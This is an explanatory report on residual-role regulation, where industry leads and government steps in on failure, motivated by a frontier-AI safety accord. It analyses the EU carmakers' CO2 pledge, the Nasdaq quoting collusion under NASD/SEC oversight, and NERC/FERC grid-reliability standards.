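# Industry Leads, Government Steps In on Failure: Residual-Role Regulation and Frontier AI Safety

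## What a residual role for government is, and why industry responds to it

Under residual-role regulation, an industry-run body makes and enforces the rules, and government acts on a matter only if that body fails to act adequately. This approach lies between self-regulation, where the state stays out, and ordinary regulation, where a ministry or agency writes binding rules from the start. Variants exist in many sectors. American stockbrokers answer first to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. In September 2026, the White House and six AI companies reached an accord that gives industry the lead on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

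*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) gives practical reasons why governments choose such a design: they lack expertise, they lack time and political attention, and they want to protect a policy from the next change of government. Governments lose some control in return, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect this loss to grow with the technical complexity of the field.

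### Four parts and three kinds of failure

An arrangement of this kind has four parts. The industry lead is the body that acts first and the subjects left to it. The trigger is the event, date or finding that entitles or obliges government to step in. The judge is whoever decides whether the trigger has been met. The fallback power is what government may do next: order the industry to write a rule, write one itself, or sanction firms directly.

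The judge's role depends on the trigger. If the trigger is a date, the judge has little to do except check whether it has passed, but if it is an "inadequate" rule, the outcome depends almost entirely on the judge, who needs a standard of adequacy and the evidence to apply it. A fallback power can also be much weaker than it looks, since an authority that may only propose a law still has to persuade a legislature to pass it.

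Inaction by industry triggers government intervention. Inaction here means that an industry body makes no rule, makes one too weak for the problem, or makes a good one but doesn't enforce it. Outsiders can easily notice a missing rule, but they need a benchmark to recognise a weak one. To find out that a rule isn't being enforced, they need information about firms' conduct, which the firms themselves usually hold.

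### How it differs from neighbouring designs

Pure self-regulation has no fallback power and no agreed trigger, meaning that nobody has stated in advance what would count as failure. An industry may adopt a code one year and drop it the next. The legislature could pass a law, but that is true of every industry.

Under direct regulation with industry advice, the agency writes the rule, and firms comment on drafts or sit on committees. If the firms say nothing, the agency still issues the rule, whereas under a residual role there would be no rule, at least for a time.

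Co-regulation is harder to separate from a residual role, partly because writers use the word differently. Broadly, it covers any arrangement in which industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or can replace them, which makes a residual role one variety of it. Héritier and Lehmkuhl reserve the term for joint rule-making by public and private actors. They also classify government's involvement by when it happens. Government may prompt the industry's own rule-making, accompany it, take part in it regularly, or wait as an announced "last resort". This timing matters more than the label, because an agency that must approve every code before it takes effect sees a bad rule while it is still a draft, whereas an authority that only waits in reserve has no routine occasion to look. Arrangements often mix the two, with daily supervision on some matters and a rarely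 used reserve power on others.

### The European carmakers' agreement

The European Union's agreement with its carmakers on carbon dioxide emissions had all four parts, and it eventually failed. In 1995 the average new car sold in the EU emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The Council, made up of the member states' ministers, wanted 120 g/km by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted binding limits and objected in principle to any agreement with the industry. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the only body that can propose its laws, chose to negotiate with the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA). On 29 June 1998 the Commission promised Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if the talks failed. ACEA made its formal pledge within a month, although it had offered most of the terms before that promise.

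The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) sets out the pledge in full. ACEA committed to cutting the average emissions of its members' new cars by 25%, to 140 g/km, by 2008. This would close about 70% of the gap between 186 and 120 g/km, and fuel-economy labels and car taxes were to close the remainder. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers' associations made the same promise for 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) described the commitments as a way to avoid EU legislation.

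ACEA was the industry lead, acting for eleven manufacturers that agreed to make "every endeavour" to help. The target was collective. The text gave no company a share of the cut, set no penalty for a company that fell behind, and kept individual companies' results out of the Commission's official reports. The first of two triggers was an "estimated target range" of 165–170 g/km for 2003, which ACEA insisted was not "a commitment of any sort". The Commission announced that if ACEA missed the range, it would review the agreement and consider a legislative proposal. The Council added a broader trigger in October 1999, when it instructed the Commission to present proposals at once if it became clear that an association would not honour its commitment. The Commission was the judge, but it drafted and agreed the yearly monitoring reports jointly with the association under review. The fallback power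 was the Commission's ability to propose a law, which Parliament and the Council would then have to adopt.

The table gives ACEA's yearly averages. The figures up to 1999 come from the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2005), and the later ones from its *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010). The two series differ by up to 2 g/km where they overlap. ACEA started at 185 g/km, 1 g/km below the whole market. For comparison, the right-hand column shows a straight line from 185 to 140 g/km, which ACEA never promised to follow.

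| Year | ACEA average (g/km) | Straight line to 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 185 |
| 1996 | 183 | 182 |
| 1997 | 180 | 178 |
| 1998 | 178 | 175 |
| 1999 | 174 | 171 |
| 2000 | 169.2 | 168 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 164 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 161 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 157 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 154 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 150 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 147 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 143 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | – |

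The figures from 2000 on include a downward correction of 0.7%, because the official test procedure changed after ACEA made its pledge. Without the correction, the 2008 average was 153.3 g/km for ACEA and 153.5 g/km for all new cars, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). With or without the correction, ACEA missed its target by more than 12 g/km and achieved a little under three quarters of the promised cut. It is unclear how much of that cut the pledge caused, since nobody can observe what carmakers would have done without it.

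ACEA had expected progress to be slow at first and faster once better fuels and new engines reached the market. Instead, its members stayed within a few grams of a straight-line path to the target until 2000 and then fell behind. The interim trigger could not catch this slowdown because the industry had set the range so loosely that ACEA reached it three years early. In its 2005 communication, the European Commission judged ACEA to be "on track" and concluded, jointly with the association, that ACEA had met every obligation so far. The same document contained evidence that ACEA was behind. A steady path to the target required cuts of about 2% a year, but ACEA had managed 1.2% in 2003 and now needed 2.8% in each remaining year. It would also no longer confirm the concluding statement of earlier reports.

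After the 2005 communication came out, Just Auto's *Belgium cars won't make 08 CO2 goal* quoted an unnamed EU source as saying that the coming miss was common knowledge inside the Commission but "politically incorrect" to mention. The campaign group Transport & Environment complained in *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* that the 2004 figures would appear some 20 months after the year had ended. They came out on 24 August 2006, in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2006). By then ACEA needed cuts of 3.3% a year. The Commission called the widening gap a "cause of concern" but again counted all obligations as met. ACEA blamed its customers, who according to Just Auto's *Belgium auto industry rejects CO2 law idea* wanted larger and safer cars and showed little interest in the most economical ones.

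On 7 February 2007, nearly two years before the deadline, the European Commission stated in its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and announced legislation. Parliament and the Council adopted the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) on 23 April 2009. It set an average of 130 g/km of CO2 for new cars, which applied to 65% of each manufacturer's cars in 2012 and to all of them only in 2015.

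The response lag is the time from the first public evidence of a failure to a binding government rule. Measured from the communication of June 2005, the lag was about 46 months. The Commission took about 19 months to declare failure, and the law took about another 26. Detection had already taken nearly 18 months, from the end of 2003 to the publication of that year's figures. After the law, almost three more years went by before any manufacturer had to meet a target.

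### Why a threat moves firms

The carmakers gave up something for a law that did not exist. A very simple model explains why. Let M be the cost to an industry of a rule that government might impose, and p the probability that it will. Let V be the cost of a voluntary programme that would make the threat go away. The industry does better by accepting the programme whenever

V ≤ p × M.

With M = 100 and p = 0.3, the expected cost of doing nothing is 30, so the industry will spend at most 30. It will refuse a programme that costs 40, even though the imposed rule would cost it 100. A government that wants a programme costing 60 has to raise p to 0.6.

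Several features of the carmakers' case fit into this inequality. The value of p was the product of two probabilities, because the Commission had to propose a law and the legislature then had to adopt it. If the industry had put those probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5, p would have been 0.3. Delay lowers M. At 5% interest, a cost of 100 due in seven years is worth about 71 today, so the most the industry will spend drops from 30 to about 21. This limit also falls if some probability q of regulation remains after the industry accepts. It becomes (p − q) × M, which is 20 if q = 0.1 and M is still 100. This helps explain a clause in ACEA's pledge in which the association assumed that its promise, as long as it kept it, was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of fuel consumption or CO2.

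The inequality limits what the industry will spend, but it does not determine how much protection the public receives. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) notes that voluntary agreements can lower compliance costs by letting firms choose their methods, so thirty units spent voluntarily may achieve more than thirty spent under a rigid rule. The full analysis, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), treats the agreement as a bargain in which the regulator also compares the offer with a law that might not pass. The level of protection then depends on the strength of the legislative threat and on which side has the bargaining power.

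Suppose, for example, that the imposed rule would prevent harm worth 200 at a cost of 100, for a net gain of 100. At p = 0.3, waiting for the law is worth 30 to the regulator. A voluntary programme that costs 10 and prevents harm worth 40 also has a net gain of 30, so the regulator has no reason to turn it down. The industry would accept a cost of up to 30. Any programme costing between 10 and 30 leaves both sides at least as well off as no agreement. The industry will settle near 10 if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the regulator can get close to 30 if it makes the offer instead.

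A voluntary agreement is thus poor evidence that firms faced a strong threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) makes a related argument about programmes in which government offers firms publicity and modest technical help. Earlier work had treated these programmes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. Lyon's model also allows a less favourable explanation, that governments use them because political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible.

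The carmakers' averages offer a rough check on the theory. They fell by 0.4% in 2005 and 0.2% in 2006, when the law was still only a possibility. After the Commission announced legislation in February 2007, they fell by 1.7% that year, 3.0% in 2008 and 4.7% in 2009, as the theory predicts if p had jumped towards 1. However, T&E's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the new fuel-saving models of 2008 not only to the coming regulation but also to record oil prices and CO2-based car taxes in several member states. The recession and government scrappage schemes then distorted the figures, especially for 2009. The recession explains less of the 2008 fall, because the average new car that year had the same engine power as in 2007 and weighed only slightly less.

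### Free riding within an industry

The industry consists of separate firms, although the discussion so far has treated it as a single actor. A law would bind every firm, and a voluntary programme that prevents the law benefits every firm, including those that contribute nothing, so each firm would prefer that the others contribute.

Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, examined this problem for an industry-wide target backed by an explicit threat of an emissions tax. They found that free riding does not necessarily destroy the agreement, because a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part. In an invented example, ten equal firms would each lose 10 if the tax came, and meeting the target costs 60 in total no matter how many firms share the work. If all ten join, each pays 6. If four drop out, the remaining six pay 10 each, the same as the tax would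 cost them. If one more left, the other five would have to pay 12 each and would be better off with the tax, so the agreement would collapse. The six therefore stay, even though the other four contribute nothing.

This is stable but fragile, and hardly fair to the firms that pay. The carmakers' agreement made free riding easier than it had to be. Because the target was collective and the official reports named no company, a manufacturer of heavy cars could leave the effort to its competitors, and the public could not tell from those reports which company was responsible for the shortfall.

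The European Union's 2009 regulation reversed both features. It gives each manufacturer its own target, based on the mass of the cars it sells, and the Commission publishes every manufacturer's result by name. A company above its target pays a premium for every car it sells. Until 2018 the premium was €5 for the first excess gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A manufacturer five grams over its target owed €235 per car, or €235 million on sales of a million cars. Manufacturers could still pool their fleets and meet a joint target, but they had to name a pool manager who was liable for the premium.

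### Where the idea comes from

This way of thinking draws on two bodies of literature. One began with the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that companies write their own rules and that the state approve them and punish violations. Ayres and Braithwaite developed this into a general theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Its best-known element is the enforcement pyramid, in which inspectors start with persuasion at the wide base and can escalate through warnings and fines to revoking a firm's licence to operate at the narrow top. They respond to cooperation with cooperation and to resistance with tougher measures. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* stresses that the strategy is forgiving as well as retaliatory, so inspectors return to softer methods once a reluctant firm begins to comply. The top of the pyramid matters even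 when nobody uses it, because a visible capacity to escalate "motivates cooperative problem solving at the base", according to Braithwaite's web page on *Responsive Regulation*.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base and command regulation at the top. A residual role resembles this pyramid but tends to have fewer steps. An inspector who deals with the same firm repeatedly can raise the pressure a little each time. After a critical annual report, however, the Commission could do little to press ACEA, short of a new statute, except warn again that one might follow.

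The other literature is about how private parties bargain when the state could intervene. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described such negotiations as taking place in the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the power of legislatures and executives to decide a matter themselves. Parties who know the state has this power bargain differently from parties left alone. Héritier and Lehmkuhl add that a firm's response to a legislative threat depends on how likely legislators are to carry it out (p in the simple model) and on what form the measure would take (M).

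Empirical work only partly supports the idea. Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), studied voluntary environmental agreements in the European paper and PVC industries. The threat of legislation prompted both industries to regulate themselves. But once they had pre-empted the law, they faced only a weak threat of legislation while carrying out their promises, and the two industries performed differently because their market incentives differed. This is a problem for any residual role, since an industry that averts legislation by promising to regulate itself loses much of its reason to keep that promise.

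A strong threat failed to produce self-regulation in at least one case. Meyer examined intermodal transport, which carries goods by more than one mode, such as rail and road. The industry considered the Commission's threat to legislate very credible, and public authorities had comparatively high control over the private process, but the self-regulation that the theory predicts did not emerge.

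## Stockbrokers: the industry's own regulator and the SEC

The European Commission could threaten the carmakers only with a law that did not yet exist, whereas in American stockbroking the law came first. The stock exchanges had disciplined their own members long before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the Act left them with the initial responsibility for doing so. As the legal scholar Jennings explains, until 1938 no similar body existed for firms that traded over the counter, meaning directly with customers and with one another. According to the SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC*, Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, worked with Senator Maloney to let this part of the market regulate itself too. Under the resulting Maloney Act, dealers organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939. It became FINRA in 2007.

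Douglas said that the exchanges would lead and government would play a "residual role", keeping a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well-oiled, cleaned and ready for use", in the hope of never firing it. People in the field still quote the phrase, and a Cato Institute paper critical of the system notes that its most ardent defenders echoed this justification decades later.

Before 1975, the SEC could generally respond to a failing industry body only by ending the body's registration or by writing rules itself, and it seldom acted, according to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD. Congress added milder sanctions in 1975. The SEC used its enforcement powers against industry bodies four times between 1980 and 1992, usually combining a formal censure with orders to improve surveillance.

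### How the system works today

A firm that deals in securities with the American public must belong to FINRA, which the industry funds. Thomas (2026) counts compulsory membership and industry funding among the main features of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Compulsory membership prevents one kind of free riding, because a broker cannot escape the rules by leaving and still stay in business.

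FINRA needs the SEC's consent to make rules. It files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or disapproves it. FINRA (2026) describes a current proposal on the outside activities of brokers' staff. On 1 May 2026, FINRA answered the public comments and filed an amendment. The same day, the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve the rule, allowing comments until 27 May and rebuttals until 10 June. Some filings, such as certain fee changes, take effect immediately. The SEC can also act quickly on larger matters. Its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996) is dated one day after the NASD filed a plan to reorganise itself.

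FINRA's staff examine firms for compliance with its own rules and with federal securities law. Much of this work is near the base of Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. In its Rapid Remediation programme, for example, FINRA tells firms about suspicious patterns in their trading so that they can correct them early. In 2025, firms resolved 602 alerts about three recently added patterns. FINRA can also discipline a member, which may appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

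The SEC can do more than veto an SRO's rules. Under the statute, which Thomas quotes, it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them, although he notes that it rarely edits them. It can also sanction an SRO that fails "without reasonable justification or excuse" to enforce the law or its own rules, and it can write rules that bind brokers directly. The SEC therefore both judges whether an SRO has failed to act and holds the power to step in, with no deadline or numerical test for when to do so. Requiring SEC approval also serves a legal purpose, because litigants have challenged FINRA's constitutionality and courts do not let private bodies make binding rules without government consent.

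### The quoting convention on Nasdaq

Approval lets the SEC see every rule that an SRO proposes, but it did not help with the system's best-documented failure, which involved a custom that nobody had written into a rule or filed.

The NASD both owned and regulated Nasdaq, an electronic stock market founded in 1971. Competing dealers called market makers each posted a "bid", the price at which they would buy a stock, and a higher "ask", the price at which they would sell it. The SEC's report gives an example with three dealers:

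| Dealer | Bid | Ask | Dealer's own spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $20¾ | 75 cents |
| B | $20¼ | $21 | 75 cents |
| C | $20½ | $21¼ | 75 cents |

The best bid is C's $20½ and the best ask is A's $20¾. The 25-cent gap between them is the "inside spread". Small investors usually had to trade at these two prices, so the spread was a cost to them.

Prices normally moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Under the convention, a market maker whose own spread was 75 cents or more quoted only in even eighths, or quarters. Two prices in quarters differ by a multiple of 25 cents, so the inside spread could never narrow to 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 instead of $125.

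Each dealer had a reason to care about its competitors' quotes. Market makers generally filled their customers' orders themselves at the best price on the Nasdaq screen, even when another dealer had quoted it. A dealer that narrowed the inside spread therefore reduced every dealer's profit per trade without necessarily winning any customers.

### Two professors and a set of prices

William Christie was a junior academic when he and Paul Schultz, a colleague at another university, found the pattern in Nasdaq quotes by chance, according to *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*, from Vanderbilt's Owen School. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 1991 prices for 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. Its comparison group was 100 stocks from the New York and American exchanges with similar prices and market values (Eisenbeiss, 2002). Odd eighths were almost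 entirely missing from the quotes of 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. In the comparison group, even eighths made up about 55% of price fractions, close to the half expected if dealers used every eighth equally.

Christie and Schultz tested whether trading activity and other known influences on spreads accounted for the gap. They also tested an earlier theory that traders use coarse prices to simplify negotiation. Neither explained the gap, which raised the question of whether dealers were implicitly colluding.

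The Los Angeles Times reported the findings on 26 May 1994, in *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms*, months before the journal published them. The NASD's chief operating officer did not dispute the wide spreads but called the study "irresponsible" and "slanderous". Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) documented in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that inside spreads in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft fell by nearly half on 27 May, and that Apple followed one trading day later. They had individual dealers' quotes only for Apple and Microsoft, and in both stocks virtually all dealers switched to odd eighths together.

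Publicity may not have been the only cause. At a meeting on 24 May at the investment bank Bear Stearns, an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads.

### What the NASD already knew

The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation in the summer of 1994, and the SEC began a formal inquiry that autumn. SEC staff subpoenaed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines, took testimony and examined more than twenty firms. They found that the convention extended far beyond the professors' sample. Of more than 1,900 domestic stocks priced above $10 on Nasdaq's main list, dealers followed the convention in over 90% and quoted about 78% only in even eighths.

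The recordings and testimony also showed that dealers maintained the convention by making harassing telephone calls to those who broke it and, in some cases, refusing to trade with them. On Instinet, a private trading system where quotes were anonymous and did not affect the Nasdaq screen, the same market makers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. A natural preference for round numbers therefore could not explain their Nasdaq quotes.

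The NASD had known the main facts for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the practice. One member called it an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who tried to narrow spreads could expect calls asking why. The committee left the matter to the traders' own trade association. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memorandum that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. The NASD did not open an investigation. When *Forbes* magazine reported the telephone calls in August 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." After the professors' study came out, the NASD commissioned research to discredit it.

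The NASD was also lenient with market makers on rules it did have. One required dealers to honour the prices they displayed, but the NASD pursued violations only after a written complaint. It brought six formal cases of this kind from 1991 to 1994 against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, generally the larger ones, and 13 in 1995, after learning of the SEC's concern. Meanwhile, it devoted substantial resources to policing firms that used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, which market makers disliked.

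The NASD's structure helps explain this imbalance. Member firms were guaranteed a majority on its board, market makers dominated the Trading Committee, and industry committees could block disciplinary cases that the staff wanted to bring. The NASD also worried about wide spreads mainly because companies might move their listings to the New York Stock Exchange, rather than because the spreads cost investors money.

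The SEC accepted some responsibility for the failure of oversight. Its Special Study of 1963 had already described dealers "holding hands", committees setting wide spreads, and a misleading appearance of competition in over-the-counter markets.

### How much harm the convention did

Economists disagreed about the professors' finding. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of academics, doubted that so many dealers could sustain collusion. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered another explanation, that dealers gained little by improving their quotes because brokers could send orders to a favoured dealer as long as that dealer matched the best price. Using ordinary characteristics, mainly price, trading volume and volatility, Godek correctly sorted 87% of 2,486 Nasdaq stocks into those with few odd eighths and those with many. Guessing "few" every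 time would have been right for 65.6%. He also found no abrupt change across the market after May 1994.

His sorting result is weaker evidence against a convention than it looks. The convention applied to stocks with wide dealer spreads, and the same characteristics influence spreads, so they would predict the missing odd eighths whether or not there was a convention. His theory also doesn't explain why dealers telephoned competitors who narrowed a quote.

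The cost to investors is harder to settle. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, followed 472 stocks that had moved to the New York or American exchange. Spreads fell much more for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths, which suggested that collusion had kept those spreads wide. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, enlarged the sample to 1,044 moves and traced the difference to a few thinly traded stocks with spreads of at least $1.50. He accepted that some dealers had probably tried to fix prices but found no support for the claim that they had succeeded. Barclay consulted for investors suing the dealers, and the NASD had once hired Benston to review the original study.

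The NASD had a legal duty to look into signs of anticompetitive conduct, and it did not, so the SEC's case against it does not depend on the size of the overcharge.

### What the authorities did, and how long it took

The Justice Department sued 24 large market makers for price fixing on 17 July 1996 and settled the same day, with the firms admitting nothing. The Justice Department (1996) explained that it had no legal authority to seek damages or fines in such a case, and it obtained unusual monitoring instead. The settlement terms in the Justice Department's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) required each firm to record and listen to at least 3.5% of its Nasdaq traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week. Government lawyers could arrive unannounced and listen in.

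The SEC censured the NASD in August 1996. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, but it accepted a long list of undertakings:

- to give the public and other constituencies a much larger part in its governance;
- to put legally trained hearing officers in charge of disciplinary hearings, although industry members would still form the majority of each panel;
- to protect its staff's regulatory decisions from members' commercial interests;
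- to build an audit trail that follows each order from receipt to execution;
- to propose a rule expressly forbidding dealers to coordinate quotes or retaliate against competitors.

The NASD authorised $25 million for surveillance, enforcement and related staff, and committed another $75 million over five years, all on top of its 1995 spending. Some reform had begun before the censure. In November 1994 the NASD had appointed a committee under the former senator Warren Rudman, which recommended separating the regulator from the market. The NASD did so in 1996 by creating two subsidiaries, NASD Regulation and the Nasdaq Stock Market.

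The SEC also wrote rules for the dealers themselves, requiring market makers to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes and to make public any better prices they were offering on systems such as Instinet. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) date the start of these rules to 20 January 1997.

| Date | Step | Months from the first press report of the study |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | NASD committee discusses the convention | −47 |
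| June 1992 | Memorandum reaches NASD management | −23 |
| August 1993 | *Forbes* reports the telephone calls | −9 |
| May 1994 | Newspapers report the professors' study | 0 |
| Autumn 1994 | SEC opens its formal inquiry | about 5 |
| September 1995 | SEC proposes new rules for dealers | 16 |
| July 1996 | Justice Department settles with 24 firms | 26 |
| August 1996 | SEC censures the NASD | about 26 |
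| January 1997 | SEC's new rules begin to apply | 32 |

The response lag was about 32 months from the newspaper reports, or 41 if the *Forbes* article counts as the first public evidence. The carmakers' lag was 46 months, not counting the wait for their targets to take effect. The SEC saved time by proposing rules during its investigation, and it did not need a legislature to pass them.

Detection was the slowest part. The study came almost four years after the 1990 committee meeting. Outside researchers could find the pattern because they had access to the quotes, but they had no access to the telephone calls behind it, so it took subpoenas to prove that dealers enforced the convention.

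### Expertise and capture

Supporters of the model argue that industry insiders understand the market, respond quickly and spare taxpayers the cost of a larger agency. The SEC made the same arguments in its 1996 report, even as it censured the NASD. At FINRA's annual conference in May 2026, the chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission called modern markets "too complex, too fast moving and too interconnected" for government agencies to oversee alone. Thomas, who wants a similar body for frontier AI, adds that Congress does not usually let agencies match industry salaries.

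The Nasdaq case complicates the argument from expertise. The members of the 1990 committee understood the convention better than almost anyone outside the trade, but many of them worked for firms that profited from it. Critics call this capture, meaning that the industry comes to control the body that is supposed to regulate it. Thomas sees a related weakness in rule-making. He argues that an SRO left alone does best for its members by writing only enough rules to satisfy the statute, so the supervisor has to be ready to act in its place.

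FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while member firms elect representatives to industry seats. The chairman in May 2026, Scott Curtis, was also chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial. The public governors can outvote the industry, but only on matters that reach the board. In 1990 the convention got no further than a committee of traders, and in 1992 the memorandum went to the NASD's executives, who did not investigate.

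## Electricity: a regulator that can order a standard but not write one

American electricity also has a self-regulatory organisation, but the agency that supervises it has a narrower fallback power than the SEC. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit body, drafts the rules for preventing large blackouts, and the industry votes on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order NERC to propose a rule on a specific subject and can reject the draft, but unlike the SEC, it cannot rewrite the text.

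### From peer pressure to law

Reliability rules for the grid were voluntary for four decades. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces them to 1962, when utilities began to write shared operating guides for their connected networks. The industry set up NERC's predecessor in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast in 1965. Peer pressure had some force, because a failure at one utility could black out its neighbours, but nobody could compel a utility to spend money.

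In 1997 NERC's expert panel called for binding rules. So did a task force advising the Department of Energy, because it thought an increasingly competitive market needed them. NERC then led the drafting of legislation that would make it a regulator, borrowing heavily from the SEC's model. Its board approved the text in February 1999 with broad industry support. Several bills in Congress included it, but none passed.

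On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to it. The rules were good, but NERC could not enforce them. On 8 August 2005 Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which put NERC's text almost word for word into section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation in 2006 and approved the first 83 binding standards in 2007, about three and a half years after the blackout, even though the industry had agreed on the legal text four years before it.

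### Who may do what

Section 215, as it stands in the U.S. Code, covers the high-voltage network and the power plants that keep it stable, but not local distribution. It divides the work as follows:

| Matter | NERC | FERC |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a standard | Drafts it and files it | Approves it or sends it back |
| A new subject | May start work on its own | May order a proposal on "a specific matter" |
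| Violations by companies | May impose penalties, which FERC can review | May impose penalties directly |
| NERC's own procedures | Proposes changes | May propose changes and put them into effect after public comment |

FERC may approve a standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, though not on questions of competition. Neither body can order a company to build new power plants or lines.

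Under the statute, FERC can take "necessary or appropriate" action against NERC to secure compliance with its orders. Thomas therefore overstates the limit in writing that FERC can order a proposal but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. But such action would fall on NERC, while most of the resistance to FERC's orders has come from the companies that vote on NERC's drafts.

### A vote that could block an order

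A team of industry volunteers normally drafts each standard. The draft then needs a two-thirds majority, weighted by sector, before NERC's board can consider it, so a little over a third of the vote can block it.

This happened in 2008, a year after FERC ordered NERC to improve a standard on how much power equipment can safely carry. Among other things, owners would have to identify the weakest component in certain critical facilities and state how much more the facility could carry without that limit. Companies objected that this was a commercial matter unrelated to reliability. FERC rejected the argument, and nobody asked it to reconsider.

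The companies raised the same objection when NERC held its vote. FERC's *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010) recounts that the draft received 70.01% support in November 2008, but NERC's rules required a second ballot because some opponents had given reasons for voting no. Support fell to 57.37% in December, and the project ended. NERC's committee started a new project without the disputed requirement.

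In March 2010 FERC used its power over NERC's procedures and gave NERC 90 days to propose a way to resolve this conflict. NERC and others challenged the decision. In September FERC said it would not dictate the content of standards. Mondaq's *FERC Confirms That NERC Must Comply With Its Directives Regarding Reliability Standards* explains that FERC also rejected the idea that NERC could "consider" an order and then decline to follow it. NERC could still develop an alternative, according to Morgan Lewis (2010). NERC filed its new rules on 23 December 2010, about nine months after the order that gave it 90 days. Section 321 of NERC's rules now lets the board bypass the usual ballot when a failed vote would keep NERC from responding to a FERC order.

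Many other orders had also gone unanswered. In a 2013 rule, FERC counted more than 150 outstanding directives to NERC and withdrew 41 to make the process more efficient.

### Metcalf: eleven weeks to a draft

On 16 April 2013, gunfire wrecked equipment at the Metcalf substation in San Jose, California. NERC's standards filled 1,778 pages, according to Energy Policy Update (2014), but none specifically required companies to protect their sites against physical attack.

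FERC did not order a new standard until almost eleven months after the attack. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Physical Security at Critical Facilities* (2014) links the decision to publicity. In February 2014, FERC's former chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, discussed the attack in a series of press interviews, and four senators wrote to FERC and NERC. On 7 March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard.

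Van Ness Feldman, a law firm, expected NERC to need its Section 321 shortcut. NERC's standards committee instead shortened the comment and voting periods, and NERC filed the draft on 23 May, 77 days after the order and 13 days before the deadline. FERC approved it on 20 November 2014, 19 months after the attack.

The standard requires owners of important transmission sites to identify those whose loss could destabilise the wider network, assess the threats to them, and carry out a security plan. An unaffiliated expert must review each step, but the owner can reject the expert's advice if it documents its reasons. Van Ness Feldman had doubted that NERC could define an "adequate" level of protection in 90 days, and the standard left each owner to design its own plan.

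FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) shows that the agency did not get everything it wanted. Its March order had asked for a procedure that would let FERC add sites to an owner's list or remove them. NERC's draft did not include one. FERC proposed in July to require it but dropped the proposal in November, when it decided that targeted audits would be enough. NERC had also limited the standard to sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. FERC feared that this undefined word would leave out critical sites but could not delete it itself, so it approved the standard with the word in place and gave NERC six months to remove it or propose another solution.

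### Winter preparation: a decade without a binding standard

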